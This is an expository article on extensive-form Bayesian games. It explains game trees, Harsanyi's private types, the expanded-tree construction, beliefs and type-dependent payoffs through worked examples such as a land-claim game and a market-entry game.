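# Extensive-form Bayesian games: sequential play with private types

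## What do game trees and private types each describe?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each participant, or player, depends on what the others do. An extensive-form Bayesian game models such a situation when the players act in some order and at least one of them has private information from the start. Poker is an example, since players bet in turn and each holds cards that the others cannot see. Other examples are a wage negotiation in which only the worker knows what other job offers are open, and a price war between two firms that do not know each other's costs.

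The model combines two older ones. The game tree, or "extensive form", goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and to Harold Kuhn in the early 1950s. It describes who moves when, and what each player has seen by then. The Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and 1968, describes what players privately know about themselves and what they believe about each other.

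### Game trees

A game tree starts at a single point, the root. At each decision node, a player chooses among the available moves, which are the branches leaving that node. Play follows the branches until it reaches a terminal node, where no moves remain. Branches never rejoin, so a terminal node identifies the whole path of play that led to it. Each terminal node has one payoff per player, a number that measures how much that player values that ending. Some nodes belong to chance (often called "nature") instead of a player. Chance has no payoffs, and its branches are selected with fixed probabilities, as when a dealer shuffles a deck.

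A small game tree in *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) has all the parts except a chance move. Player 1 chooses X, Y or Z. Z ends the game immediately. After X or Y, player 2 chooses x or y, and the game ends.

| Path of play | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2 | 4 |
| X, then x | 4 | 2 |
| X, then y | 1 | 1 |
| Y, then x | 5 | 2 |
| Y, then y | 0 | 3 |

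When player 2 moves, player 2 knows that player 1 did not choose Z, but not whether player 1 chose X or Y. The nodes after X and Y therefore form one information set, which is a set of decision nodes that the player moving there cannot tell apart. The same moves must be available at every node in the set, because otherwise the player could use the available moves to tell the nodes apart. Player 2 would like to choose x after X and y after Y, but cannot do so because the two nodes are in the same information set. In chess, by contrast, every information set contains a single node, since both players see the whole board and every move.

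A pure strategy specifies one move for each of a player's information sets, including those that play may never reach. In Osborne's tree, player 2 has only two pure strategies, x and y. If player 2 could distinguish X from Y, there would be four, because each strategy would have to specify a move for each case.

Players can also randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one complete plan at random before play begins and then follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player randomises independently over moves at each information set. The difference can matter when a player forgets. Suppose someone chooses left or right twice and, at the second choice, no longer remembers the first. A mixed strategy can put probability one half on "left both times" and one half on "right both times". No behaviour strategy can do this, because two independent random choices always match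 only if each is certain to give the same result.

Perfect recall rules out such cases, because a player who has it never forgets their own earlier moves or anything else they once knew. By Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, one that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability. Under perfect recall, we can therefore use behaviour strategies without loss of generality, and they are much easier to read off a tree.

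When any player randomises, the players' strategies produce a lottery over terminal nodes, so players need a way to rank lotteries. The standard method is to rank them by expected utility, which is the sum of the payoffs at the terminal nodes, each weighted by the probability of reaching that node. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave conditions on a person's preferences under which payoffs can be chosen so that expected utility represents those preferences. The payoffs therefore reflect both how a player ranks the endings and how much risk the player would accept for a chance at a better one.

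In Osborne's tree, suppose player 1 chooses X or Y with probability one half each, and player 2 does the same with x and y. Each of the four terminal nodes they can reach then has probability one quarter. Player 1's expected payoff is (4 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.5, and player 2's is (2 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2. Player 1 would also expect 2.5 from X alone or Y alone, but 2 from Z. Player 2 would expect 2 from either move. Neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

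### Private types

In a basic Bayesian game, all players choose their actions at the same time. Each player $i$ has a type $t_i$, which represents whatever that player privately knows at the start. A type profile $t$ lists every player's type, and the prior $q$ is a probability distribution over type profiles. Player $i$'s payoff $u_i(t, a)$ depends on the type profile $t$ and on the list $a$ of the players' actions. Players know their own types. Everything else in the description is common knowledge, meaning that all players know it, all know that all know it, and so on.

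Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes the assumption that types affect only payoffs, and never the available actions, as mild. If a player might lack some action, the modeller can include it anyway and give it a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. The notes consider the shared prior a demanding assumption, because it implies that players who disagree do so only because they have different information.

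A player who learns their own type revises the prior by Bayes' rule. The procedure is to keep only the type profiles that agree with what the player now knows and to rescale their probabilities so that they add up to one. Writing $t_{-i}$ for the types of everyone except player $i$,

$$q(t_{-i} \mid t_i) = \frac{q(t_i, t_{-i})}{\sum_{t'_{-i}} q(t_i, t'_{-i})}.$$

Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Bayesian Games*, use a prior over two players with two types each:

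| | Player 2 is type C | Player 2 is type D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is type A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Player 1 is type B | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Before learning their own type, player 1 assigns probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 to player 2 being type C. If player 1 learns that they are type A, they drop the bottom row and rescale the top one, which raises the probability of C to 0.3/0.4, or three quarters. If player 1 is type B instead, the probability falls to 0.2/0.6, or one third. Player 1's own type is evidence about player 2's because the types are correlated under the prior; if they were independent, learning one's own type would not change the probability.

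A strategy in a Bayesian game assigns to each of a player's types an action, or a probability distribution over actions. Write $\sigma_j(a_j \mid t_j)$ for the probability that player $j$ takes action $a_j$ when of type $t_j$. The expected utility of player $i$, once $i$ knows their own type, is

$$U_i(\sigma \mid t_i) = \sum_{t_{-i}} q(t_{-i} \mid t_i) \sum_{a} \Big( \prod_j \sigma_j(a_j \mid t_j) \Big)\, u_i(t, a).$$

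The outer sum is over the other players' possible types, and the inner sum is over all players' possible actions. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies in which no player, given any type that has positive probability, could get a higher $U_i$ by choosing a different action while the other players' strategies stay fixed.

A market-entry game illustrates the definition. A newcomer decides whether to enter a market. At the same time, the incumbent firm, whose costs are low or high, decides whether to cut its price or keep it. Each cell gives the newcomer's payoff and then the incumbent's, using invented numbers.

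| | Low cost, cut | Low cost, keep | High cost, cut | High cost, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | −2, 2 | 2, 1 | −2, −1 | 2, 1 |
| Stay out | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

A low-cost incumbent does better by cutting its price, whatever the newcomer does, and a high-cost incumbent does better by keeping its price. If the prior probability of low costs is one quarter, entry yields the newcomer ¼ × (−2) + ¾ × 2 = 1, compared with 0 from staying out. In equilibrium, the newcomer therefore enters, the low-cost type cuts its price and the high-cost type keeps its price. If the prior probability of low costs is three quarters instead, with the same payoffs in the table, entry yields −1 and the newcomer stays out.

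It makes almost no difference whether players optimise before or after they learn their types. A player's expected utility before learning their type is the average of $U_i(\sigma \mid t_i)$ over that player's types. As Leyton-Brown and Wright point out, the term for one type does not depend on what the player would do as another, so maximising the average maximises the term for every type with positive probability. A type with probability zero has no weight in the average, so even a foolish action by that type does not lower the average. If there are finitely many players, actions and types, at least one Bayesian Nash equilibrium exists, though it may require randomisation.

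### How Harsanyi turned incomplete into imperfect information

Game theorists distinguish between imperfect and incomplete information. A game has imperfect information when some player has to move without having seen an earlier move by another player or by chance. It has incomplete information when some player does not know the rules of the game, most often somebody's payoffs. Poker has only imperfect information, because players cannot see each other's hands but know the deck, the order of betting and what the pot is worth. Two firms that do not know each other's costs have incomplete information, because each can see the other's prices but not how much profit they bring.

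Before Harsanyi, the theory could handle poker but not the two firms. *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously* (Morris, 2018), a talk about Harsanyi's legacy, quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern admitting in 1944 that they could not avoid assuming fully informed players. Morris suggests that almost all economic environments of interest involve incomplete information, so the gap was large.

The obstacle was a regress. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, because those costs affect firm 2's price. It also depends on what firm 1 believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on, with no natural place to stop. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, accepted that these beliefs could be written as probability distributions over probability distributions, but thought the result would be "extremely complicated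 and cumbersome" and proposed an alternative.

Harsanyi added a lottery to the start of the game. Chance moves first and draws every player's type from a distribution that all players know. Each player then sees only their own type. All players now know the rules, because the rules include the lottery, its probabilities and the payoffs for every type profile. They still don't know which types chance drew for the others, so the game is one of imperfect information, which game theorists already had tools to analyze.

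In Harsanyi's version of the two-firm example, chance makes four draws, two for each firm. One determines the firm's costs and financial resources, and the other determines how much it learns about its rival. A firm's type is its pair of draws, so it includes the firm's information as well as its costs and resources. Each firm's beliefs about costs, and about the other's beliefs, follow from one joint distribution by Bayes' rule, so the modeler doesn't have to specify an endless regress of beliefs level by level.

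The device also covers more than uncertainty about payoffs in the narrow sense. Harsanyi listed three things a player might not know: the physical outcome of a set of strategies, how much some player values that outcome, and which strategies some player has available. Not knowing either of the first two already means not knowing a payoff function. He reduced the third to the same form with the unattractive-action trick described above.

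Harsanyi postulated, but did not prove, that the game with the lottery is equivalent to the original. He reasoned that a player who maximises expected utility uses a subjective probability of one third exactly as they would use a known frequency of one third, so they should make the same decisions in both games if the probabilities are the same. This requires a single prior from which everyone's beliefs follow, and Harsanyi acknowledged that sometimes none exists. When one does, he showed in the 1968 sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, that each Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery corresponds to what he called a Bayesian equilibrium point of the original game, and vice versa.

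The lottery is often a fiction, since a firm does not first exist without costs and then draw them. Harsanyi himself called the assumption unrealistic. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, suggested a variant to him that avoids it. In Selten's version, every type is a separate player who chooses a strategy knowing their own type, and the lottery determines which of these players take part. A game between two firms with three types each becomes a game among six players. Harsanyi considered the two versions essentially equivalent, and Osborne's textbook-style definition of equilibrium in a Bayesian game also treats each pair of player and type as a player. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, warns that although one mathematical structure can represent both a real chance move and ignorance of the game, the two interpretations differ in important ways.

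Harsanyi presented a first version of the paper at a conference in Princeton in April 1965 and revised it after discussions with Selten, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler at a workshop in Jerusalem that autumn. In 1994 he shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Selten and John Nash. According to Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, it was the first that the Swedish academy gave to game theorists.

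### What each model lacks alone

In a Bayesian game with simultaneous moves, each player commits to an action before knowing anyone else's. As Osborne notes, a modeller can fit a sequential situation into this format by treating a whole contingent plan as a single action. The resulting model no longer shows the order of moves. Leyton-Brown and Wright illustrate the limitation with a card game. Two players each draw a card that sets the size of their car, then play chicken, driving at each other and deciding whether to swerve. If they collide, the payoffs depend on both cards. The game resembles poker, except that neither player learns anything about the other's card before choosing, whereas poker players can draw conclusions from the bets they see.

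A plain game tree can show the bet but has no explicit place for private payoffs. It attaches one number per player to each terminal node, so it has nowhere explicit to record that the same ending is worth 3 to one type and 0 to another. The modeller can get the effect by putting Harsanyi's lottery at the root and copying the rest of the tree once for each type profile. Leyton-Brown and Wright do this for a game with four type profiles and two moves for each player, which gives sixteen terminal nodes. They call the format cumbersome, but sensible when players move in turn and see some of each other's moves. The sixteen endings are the same four sequences of moves repeated for each type profile, but the tree doesn't mark them as copies. A reader therefore has to compare the branches to find out whether the types changed the available moves, the information or only the payoffs. Writing the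 moves once, with the types and the prior listed beside them, avoids this, but the payoffs then depend on both the type profile and the terminal node.

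## How is a tree combined with types and a prior?

Geffner and Halpern (2023), in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, define the combined model in one sentence of an appendix. They take an extensive-form game, add a set of type profiles and a commonly known distribution over them, and let each player's utility depend on both the type profile and the terminal node. They "leave formal details to the reader" because their paper is about when players can replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves. The details are not difficult, but they determine what each player knows at each point in the game, and the definition omits information sets.

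### The definition

Geffner and Halpern write an ordinary extensive-form game as $(P, G, M, U, R)$ and an ordinary Bayesian game as $(P, T, q, A, U)$. The combined game needs everything on both lists except the action sets $A$, since the tree already shows which moves are available where:

$$\Gamma = (P, G, M, R, T, q, U).$$

| Component | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $P$ | The players, 1 to $n$ |
| $G$ | The base tree, with nodes $v$, moves $A(v)$ at each non-terminal node, and terminal nodes $Z$ |
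| $M$ | Who moves at each non-terminal node: a player, or chance with fixed probabilities |
| $R$ | Each player's information sets in the base tree |
| $T$ | The possible type profiles $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ |
| $q$ | The prior, a probability distribution on $T$ |
| $U$ | A payoff function $u_i(t, z)$ for each player |

All these sets are finite. Geffner and Halpern have no chance moves inside the tree, but such moves are useful for modeling events like a dealer turning over cards halfway through a hand. They also specify what each player can distinguish at every non-terminal node, including nodes where someone else moves, to work out what a coalition would know if its members pooled their information. For players who act alone, it is enough to specify this at the nodes where they move.

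*Modeling Other Players with Bayesian Beliefs for Games with Incomplete Information* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2024) uses a similar list. It adds a type set and a type distribution to the usual description of a game tree, with a separate payoff function on terminal nodes for each $\theta$, its symbol for types. It also puts the same index $\theta$ on every player's strategy, so the reader has to add the restriction that a player's moves can depend only on that player's own type. In the expanded tree, the information sets impose this restriction.

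### The expanded tree

The expanded tree is an ordinary game tree that represents the whole of $\Gamma$. Its construction uses Harsanyi's lottery:

1. Chance moves at a new root. There is one branch for each type profile $t$, and chance takes it with probability $q(t)$.
2. A complete copy of the base tree hangs from each branch. A node below the root is therefore a pair $(t, v)$, where $t$ identifies the copy and $v$ the position within it.
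3. The same player moves at $(t, v)$ as at $v$, with the same moves. If a move leads from $v$ to $w$ in the base tree, it leads from $(t, v)$ to $(t, w)$ in the expanded tree.
4. Player $i$'s payoff at the terminal node $(t, z)$ is $u_i(t, z)$.
5. Player $i$ cannot tell $(t, v)$ from $(t', v')$ exactly when $t_i = t'_i$ and $v$ and $v'$ are in the same information set of player $i$ in the base tree.

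Each information set $I$ of player $i$ in the base tree thus becomes a family of information sets, one for each type:

$$I(t_i) = \{(t', v) : t' \in T,\ t'_i = t_i,\ v \in I\}.$$

Step 5 requires $t_i = t'_i$ so that players know their own types, and it requires $v$ and $v'$ to share an information set so that players do not see moves that the base tree hides from them. The result is a valid game tree because every node in $I(t_i)$ has the same moves as $I$ has in the base tree.

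In Osborne's small tree from the previous section, player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 chose X or Y. If player 1 also has two possible types, player 2's information set grows from two nodes to four, because player 2 does not know player 1's type or move. *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information*, a 2024 paper, uses the same construction for bidders who do not know each other's types. In the first round, player 1 cannot distinguish the node with types $(t_1, t_2)$ from the one with types $(t_1, t'_2)$. The authors point out that they can draw this tree only because their type distributions are discrete.

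The expanded tree can be very large. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player starts with two private cards, so there are 1,326 × 1,225 = 1,624,350 type profiles, and the expanded tree contains one copy of the betting tree for each.

In *Multistage Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Battigalli (2026) draws the copies of the tree as a forest, with no common root, and uses dashed lines to connect nodes that a player cannot distinguish. This suits situations in which Harsanyi's lottery is only a fiction. For a small poker game, where someone actually shuffles the cards, Battigalli adds the chance move at the root. The information sets are the same with or without the root.

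### The claim example

In a small example, player 2 holds a piece of land. Player 1 either makes no claim to it (N), which ends the game, or claims it (C). After a claim, player 2 either fights (F) or gives way (G). The base tree therefore has three terminal nodes, N, CG and CF.

Player 1 is either Strong or Weak, each with prior probability one half, and only player 1 knows which. Player 2 has one type, so a type profile is player 1's type. The expanded tree has two copies of the base tree, with six terminal nodes, or leaves, in total. The game has two versions, A and B, which differ only in player 2's payoff from fighting a Weak claimant.

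| Leaf | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff, version A | Player 2's payoff, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Strong, N) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (Strong, CG) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (Strong, CF) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (Weak, N) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (Weak, CG) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (Weak, CF) | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The expanded tree has three information sets.

| Who moves | Nodes in the information set | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, if Strong | (Strong, start) | N or C |
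| Player 1, if Weak | (Weak, start) | N or C |
| Player 2, after a claim | (Strong, C) and (Weak, C) | F or G |

Player 2 sees the claim but not the claimant's type. In version A, player 2 does not need to know the type, because giving way is better than fighting in either case. In version B, player 2 would like to fight a Weak claimant and give way to a Strong one, but has to choose the same move, or the same probabilities of each move, for both.

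### Strategies and memory

A behaviour strategy in the expanded tree specifies a probability distribution over moves at every $I(t_i)$, that is, for every pair of a type $t_i$ and a base-tree information set $I$. The probability that player $i$ of type $t_i$ chooses move $a$ at $I$ is $\sigma_i(a \mid t_i, I)$. A pure strategy specifies a single move for each pair. In the claim example, player 1 has four pure strategies, since each of the two types can choose N or C, and player 2 has two.

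Let $\pi_\sigma(z \mid t)$ be the probability that play ends at $z$ when the type profile is $t$. It is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way to $z$, where each player moves as their own type prescribes. Player $i$'s expected utility before anyone learns their type is then

$$U_i(\sigma) = \sum_{t \in T} q(t) \sum_{z \in Z} \pi_\sigma(z \mid t)\, u_i(t, z).$$

Suppose in the claim example the Strong type always claims, the Weak type claims with probability one half, and player 2 fights with probability one quarter. The leaf (Strong, CG) has probability ½ × 1 × ¾ = 3/8, and (Strong, CF) has probability 1/8. The Weak leaves have probabilities 1/4 for N, 3/16 for CG and 1/16 for CF. Player 1's expected payoff is 3/8 − 1/8 + 3/16 − 2/16 = 5/16. Player 2's is 15/16 in version A and 17/16 in version B. These strategies only illustrate the arithmetic, and there is no reason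 yet to think rational players would choose them.

*Sequential Games* (2026), part of a textbook by Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito, warns that the step from one-shot to sequential Bayesian games looks so smooth that readers may miss a new problem. In a one-shot game, the modeller can simply state what each type believes about the others. Once players see each other's moves, their later beliefs also depend on how they think the others' types affect their behaviour. With the strategies above, a claim comes from a Strong player with probability 1/2 and from a Weak one with probability 1/4, so after a claim player 2 should lower the probability of Weak from one half to one third. If both types always claimed, it would stay at one half.

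In the same textbook, players are "born" with their private information, so there is no stage at which they are still waiting to learn their types. A strategy there specifies moves only as a function of what has happened so far, and a "choice rule" assigns such a strategy to each type. A choice rule contains the same information as a pure strategy in the expanded tree. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito also offer a reading of behaviour strategies in which nobody randomises. If player 1 comes from a large population, a claim probability of one half for the Weak type can mean that half of the Weak people always claim and the other half never do.

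Behaviour strategies can replace mixed strategies without loss only under perfect recall, so it matters whether adding types could destroy perfect recall. The definition in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) makes this easy to check. Player $i$ has perfect recall if, for each of $i$'s information sets, the path to every node in it passes through the same list of $i$'s earlier information sets, with the same move by $i$ at each. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) has a similar notion, the record of a player's experience.

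If player $i$ has perfect recall in the base tree, then player $i$ also has perfect recall in the expanded tree. To prove this, take two nodes $(t, v)$ and $(t', v')$ in the same information set of player $i$ in the expanded tree. By construction, $t_i = t'_i$, and $v$ and $v'$ are in the same information set $I$ of the base tree. Since player $i$ has perfect recall there, the lists for $v$ and $v'$ are identical, say $(I_1, a_1), \dots, (I_k, a_k)$. In the expanded tree, the path to $(t, v)$ starts with chance's draw, which is not a move by player $i$, and then follows the path to $v$ inside copy $t$. Its list is therefore $(I_1(t_i), a_1), \dots, (I_k(t_i), a_k)$. The list for $(t', v')$ has $t'_i$ in place of $t_i$, so the two lists are identical because $t_i = t'_i$. The argument requires players to remember their types. If a player moved twice and the second information set contained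 nodes with different values of $t_i$, the lists for those nodes would differ at the first move.

A player who forgets something in the base tree also forgets it in the expanded tree, because each copy contains the same pair of nodes with different lists. Adding types therefore neither creates nor removes failures of memory.

### Versions with observed actions

Much of the literature uses narrower definitions. One is the "Bayesian extensive game with observable actions" from Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), which Peck's lecture notes, *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, reproduce. All players see every move as soon as it is made, although several may move at once. Chance draws each player's type independently from a finite set, and every type has positive probability. The prior is therefore a product, $q(t) = p_1(t_1) \times \dots \times p_n(t_n)$.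 Payoffs depend on the type profile and the terminal node, as in Geffner and Halpern's recipe.

These restrictions make beliefs much simpler. At the start of each round, a player knows all the earlier moves, so that player's information set has only one node for each combination of the other players' types. Players 2 and 3 have seen the same moves, and because types are independent, they learn nothing about player 1's type from their own. The definition of equilibrium can therefore use a single belief about player 1's type that all the other players share. The claim example belongs to this class, but Osborne's tree with types added does not, because player 2 cannot see whether player 1 chose X or Y.

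Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito also assume observed actions but not a shared prior. Each type $t_i$ has its own initial belief $p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ about the others' types. The player actually uses this belief, which may be correlated with the player's own type. Their general definition also allows for facts that no player knows, such as whether there is oil under the disputed land. In the notation used here, one can represent such a fact as the type of an additional player who never moves.

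For any such beliefs, it is easy to construct a prior for player $i$ alone. Choose any distribution $\lambda_i$ that gives all of $i$'s types positive probability, and set

$$P_i(t_i, t_{-i}) = \lambda_i(t_i)\, p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i).$$

Summing over $t_{-i}$ shows that type $t_i$ has probability $\lambda_i(t_i)$ under $P_i$, and dividing by this probability recovers the original belief. If player $i$ has at least two types, infinitely many priors yield the same beliefs. These priors differ only in the probabilities they assign to player $i$'s own types, and player $i$ already knows their own type when choosing a move. Starting from priors therefore loses no generality as long as different players may have different priors, as Battigalli (2026) notes in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*.

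Requiring everyone to have the same prior restricts the beliefs players can hold when two or more have private information. Suppose both of player 1's types think player 2 is equally likely to be type C, while player 2 thinks player 1 is more likely to be type A when player 2 is C than when player 2 is D. Player 1 treats the types as independent, but player 2 treats them as correlated, so no single prior that gives every type positive probability can produce both sets of beliefs. This conflict cannot arise with only one informed player. In the claim example, player 1's beliefs are trivial and follow from any prior that gives both types positive probability, so player 2's belief can serve as the prior for both players. Battigalli (2026) uses the same fact in *Multistage Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* for a game with the same structure.

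### Type-dependent moves and later information

In the definition above, types do not change which moves are available. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito point out that one can let player $i$'s moves depend on $t_i$ without changing the substance of their results. Player $i$ knows $t_i$, and so always knows which moves are available. If $i$'s moves depended on another player's type, $i$ could learn about that type from the available moves, and the information sets would have to be split to reflect this.

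The alternative from the previous section, which gives every type the move but makes it very unattractive to some, can cause more problems in a sequential game. Suppose a Strong player 1 can show player 2 a document proving that she is Strong. If the Weak type has no such move, player 2 knows after seeing the document that player 1 is Strong. If the Weak type has the move at a terrible payoff, player 2's information set also contains a Weak node. When neither type's strategy is to show the document, Bayes' rule does not determine player 2's belief after seeing it, and a weak solution concept may allow player 2 to conclude that player 1 is Weak.

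Information that arrives after the start has to be modelled in the tree. Suppose that after a claim, player 2 receives a scout's report on player 1's strength that is right with probability three quarters, and then decides whether to fight. The modeller can add a chance move after C whose outcome only player 2 sees. Its probabilities depend on player 1's type, so the definition above has to be extended slightly. Poker needs the same extension, because the cards still in the deck depend on the cards the players hold. With the report added, each type leads to five leaves, one after N and four after C, for ten in all.

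Alternatively, player 2 could hear the report before the game starts. The report is then player 2's type, and the two players' types are correlated:

| | Player 2 hears "Strong" | Player 2 hears "Weak" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is Strong | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Player 1 is Weak | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The game now has four copies of the base tree and twelve leaves, but the players' strategic problem is the same as with the later report, because player 2 has no decision to make before a claim and player 1 never sees the report. The timing would matter if player 2 could act before player 1's move, for example by building a fence.

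### Impossible type profiles

Types can be so strongly correlated that some combinations never occur. In Battigalli's small poker game, each of two players receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player has three possible types, but the players cannot hold the same card, so three of the nine combinations are impossible. The prior gives each of the other six probability 1/6. This game is outside Osborne and Rubinstein's class, which requires independent types, because independent draws would give two jacks a probability of 1/9.

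The modeller can leave the three impossible combinations out of $T$ or include them with probability zero. Expected utility before play is the same either way, because copies of the tree with probability zero add nothing to it. But if the copies are included, player 2's information set when holding the queen contains a node at which player 1 also holds the queen, and some definitions of equilibrium would let player 2 assign positive probability to that node after an unexpected move, so it is safer to leave such combinations out.

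But something can have probability zero and still be possible. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito describe someone who is certain that an urn holds no more than five balls. This person gives probability zero to one tenth of the balls being white, but can still calculate that, if that were the proportion, two draws with replacement would both be black with probability 81/100. Similarly, player 2 might be certain that player 1 is Strong and later see a move that only a Weak player would make. If the modeller wants player 2 to be able to reconsider, $T$ has to include the Weak type, even if its prior probability is zero.

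Keeping a zero-probability type creates a problem when other players also have private types. Bayes' rule cannot determine what that type believes about them, because the formula would divide by zero. Osborne and Rubinstein avoid the problem by requiring every type to have positive probability. In Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito's version, the modeller specifies each type's initial belief directly, so even a type that everyone else has ruled out has beliefs.

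## What does it mean for payoffs to depend on types and terminal nodes?

The payoff function $u_i(t, z)$ gives player $i$'s utility when the type profile is $t$ and play ends at $z$. We can write it as a table with a row for every type profile and a column for every terminal node. In the claim example, each player's table has two rows and three columns, and its six entries correspond to the six leaves of the expanded tree. Players know the whole table but may not know which row applies.

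### Expected payoffs before and during play

Since players rarely know both $t$ and $z$ when they choose, they have to average over what they do not know. Before anyone learns a type, player $i$'s expected payoff is the $U_i(\sigma)$ of the previous section, an average over all type profiles and terminal nodes. After learning $t_i$, player $i$ averages only over the other players' types, using the revised prior:

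$$U_i(\sigma \mid t_i) = \sum_{t_{-i}} q(t_{-i} \mid t_i) \sum_{z} \pi_\sigma(z \mid t)\, u_i(t, z).$$

At a later information set $I(t_i)$, player $i$ may also be unsure which moves led there. Let $\mu(t, v)$ be the probability that $i$ assigns to the node $(t, v)$ in that set, and let $\pi_\sigma(z \mid t, v)$ be the probability that play ends at $z$ once it has reached $(t, v)$. The expected payoff is then

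$$V_i(\sigma, \mu \mid I(t_i)) = \sum_{(t, v) \in I(t_i)} \mu(t, v) \sum_{z} \pi_\sigma(z \mid t, v)\, u_i(t, z).$$

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) defines a player's conditional expected utility at a node as the inner sum. If the strategies reach the information set with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines $\mu$, which gives each node a probability proportional to $q(t)\,\pi_\sigma(v \mid t)$, the probability of drawing $t$ and then reaching $v$.

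Suppose again that the Strong type always claims, the Weak type claims with probability one half, and player 2 fights with probability one quarter. Player 1's expected payoff is 1/2 if Strong and 1/8 if Weak, which average to the 5/16 calculated earlier. After a claim, player 2 believes player 1 is Weak with probability one third. In version B, fighting then yields ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0 and giving way yields 1, so player 2 would do better never to fight.

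For players who maximise expected utility, it hardly matters whether they plan before or after learning their types. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) shows that plans made before and after learning one's type may conflict when players use other measures of risk. The simplest such measure is a plan's worst-case payoff. If player 2 fights a claim with probability 2/5, claiming is worth 0.2 to the Strong type and −0.2 to the Weak type. Before learning her type, a worst-case player 1 is indifferent between never claiming and claiming only if Strong, because the worst result of either plan is 0. Once she learns that she is Strong, she strictly prefers to claim. A player who maximises expected utility would have preferred claiming only if Strong from the start, since that plan is worth 0.1 on average.

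### Private and interdependent values

Player $i$ has private values if the only type that affects $i$'s payoff is $i$'s own, so that for fixed $t_i$ and $z$, $u_i(t, z)$ is the same for every $t_{-i}$. Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015) describes such players as knowing their own payoffs. If other players' types also affect $i$'s payoff, player $i$ has interdependent values.

*Bayesian Games* (Narahari, 2012) describes a bargaining game with private values, taken from a textbook by the economist Roger Myerson. A seller and a buyer each know their own value for an object, and each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. They announce bids at the same time and trade at the average of the two bids if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. A seller who values the object at 40 and sells it for 60 gains 20, whatever the object is worth to the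 buyer.

Players with private values still need beliefs about others' types, because types affect behaviour. In the market-entry game from the first section, the incumbent's costs do not affect the newcomer's payoff directly, but they determine whether the incumbent cuts its price.

*Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability* (Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi, 2009) gives an example of interdependent values. An object is worth either 0 or 90 to both of two players, with equal probability. Each player's type is a private signal, low or high, which is right with probability two thirds. Both signals are low with probability 5/18, and the object is worth 90 in 1/5 of those cases, so its average value given two low signals is 90/5 = 18. The average is 45 with one signal of each kind and 72 with two high signals. A player who knows only their own signal therefore doesn't know which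 of these averages applies.

The numbers 18, 45 and 72 are also an example of how a modeller can remove a fact that no player knows. In the previous section, such a fact was the type of an extra player who never moves. If nobody learns more about it during play, the modeller can instead average the payoffs over its possible values and use the result as $u_i(t, z)$.

The distinction matters in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With private values, bidding one's own value is optimal whatever the others do, because a higher bid only adds wins at prices above that value and a lower bid only gives up wins at prices below it. For Bergemann and colleagues' object, a player with a low signal expects a value of 30 and a player with a high signal expects 60. If both players bid these amounts, a player with a low signal faces what economists call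 the winner's curse, because that player can win only by tying with another low bidder and then pays 30 for an object worth 18 on average.

A player's value can also depend on another's type for psychological reasons, as when a collector wants a painting more because a rival wants it. Bergemann and colleagues point out that an observer cannot distinguish this from interdependence due to information by looking at behaviour in simultaneous-move games.

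One game can combine both kinds of values. In the claim example, player 1 has private values and player 2 has interdependent values. Michael Spence's model of education, as Peck's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* presents it, has the same structure. A worker with productivity $\theta$ chooses an education level $e$, and an employer who sees $e$ but not $\theta$ sets a wage $w$. The worker's payoff is $w - e/\theta$, which depends on no one else's type. The employer's payoff is $-(w - \theta)^2$, which depends on the worker's type.

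### What a terminal node can record

Some models define preferences over outcomes, which several terminal nodes can share. In *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (2024), a function assigns an outcome to each terminal node, and players rank only the outcomes. A player must therefore value two paths equally if they lead to the same outcome. If the outcome in the claim example were only who ends up with the land, player 2 would value keeping it after a fight as much as keeping it unchallenged. With payoffs defined on terminal nodes, player 2's payoff from keeping the land can be lower after a fight.

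Because only one path leads from the root to $z$, a payoff $u_i(t, z)$ can depend on anything on that path, including the order of moves, delays, chance events and moves that player $i$ never saw. In Spence's model, the worker's payoff depends on both the education she chooses at the start and the wage she receives at the end. If players earn something at each stage, as firms do in a long price war, the modeller can add up the earnings along the path to get the payoff at $z$.

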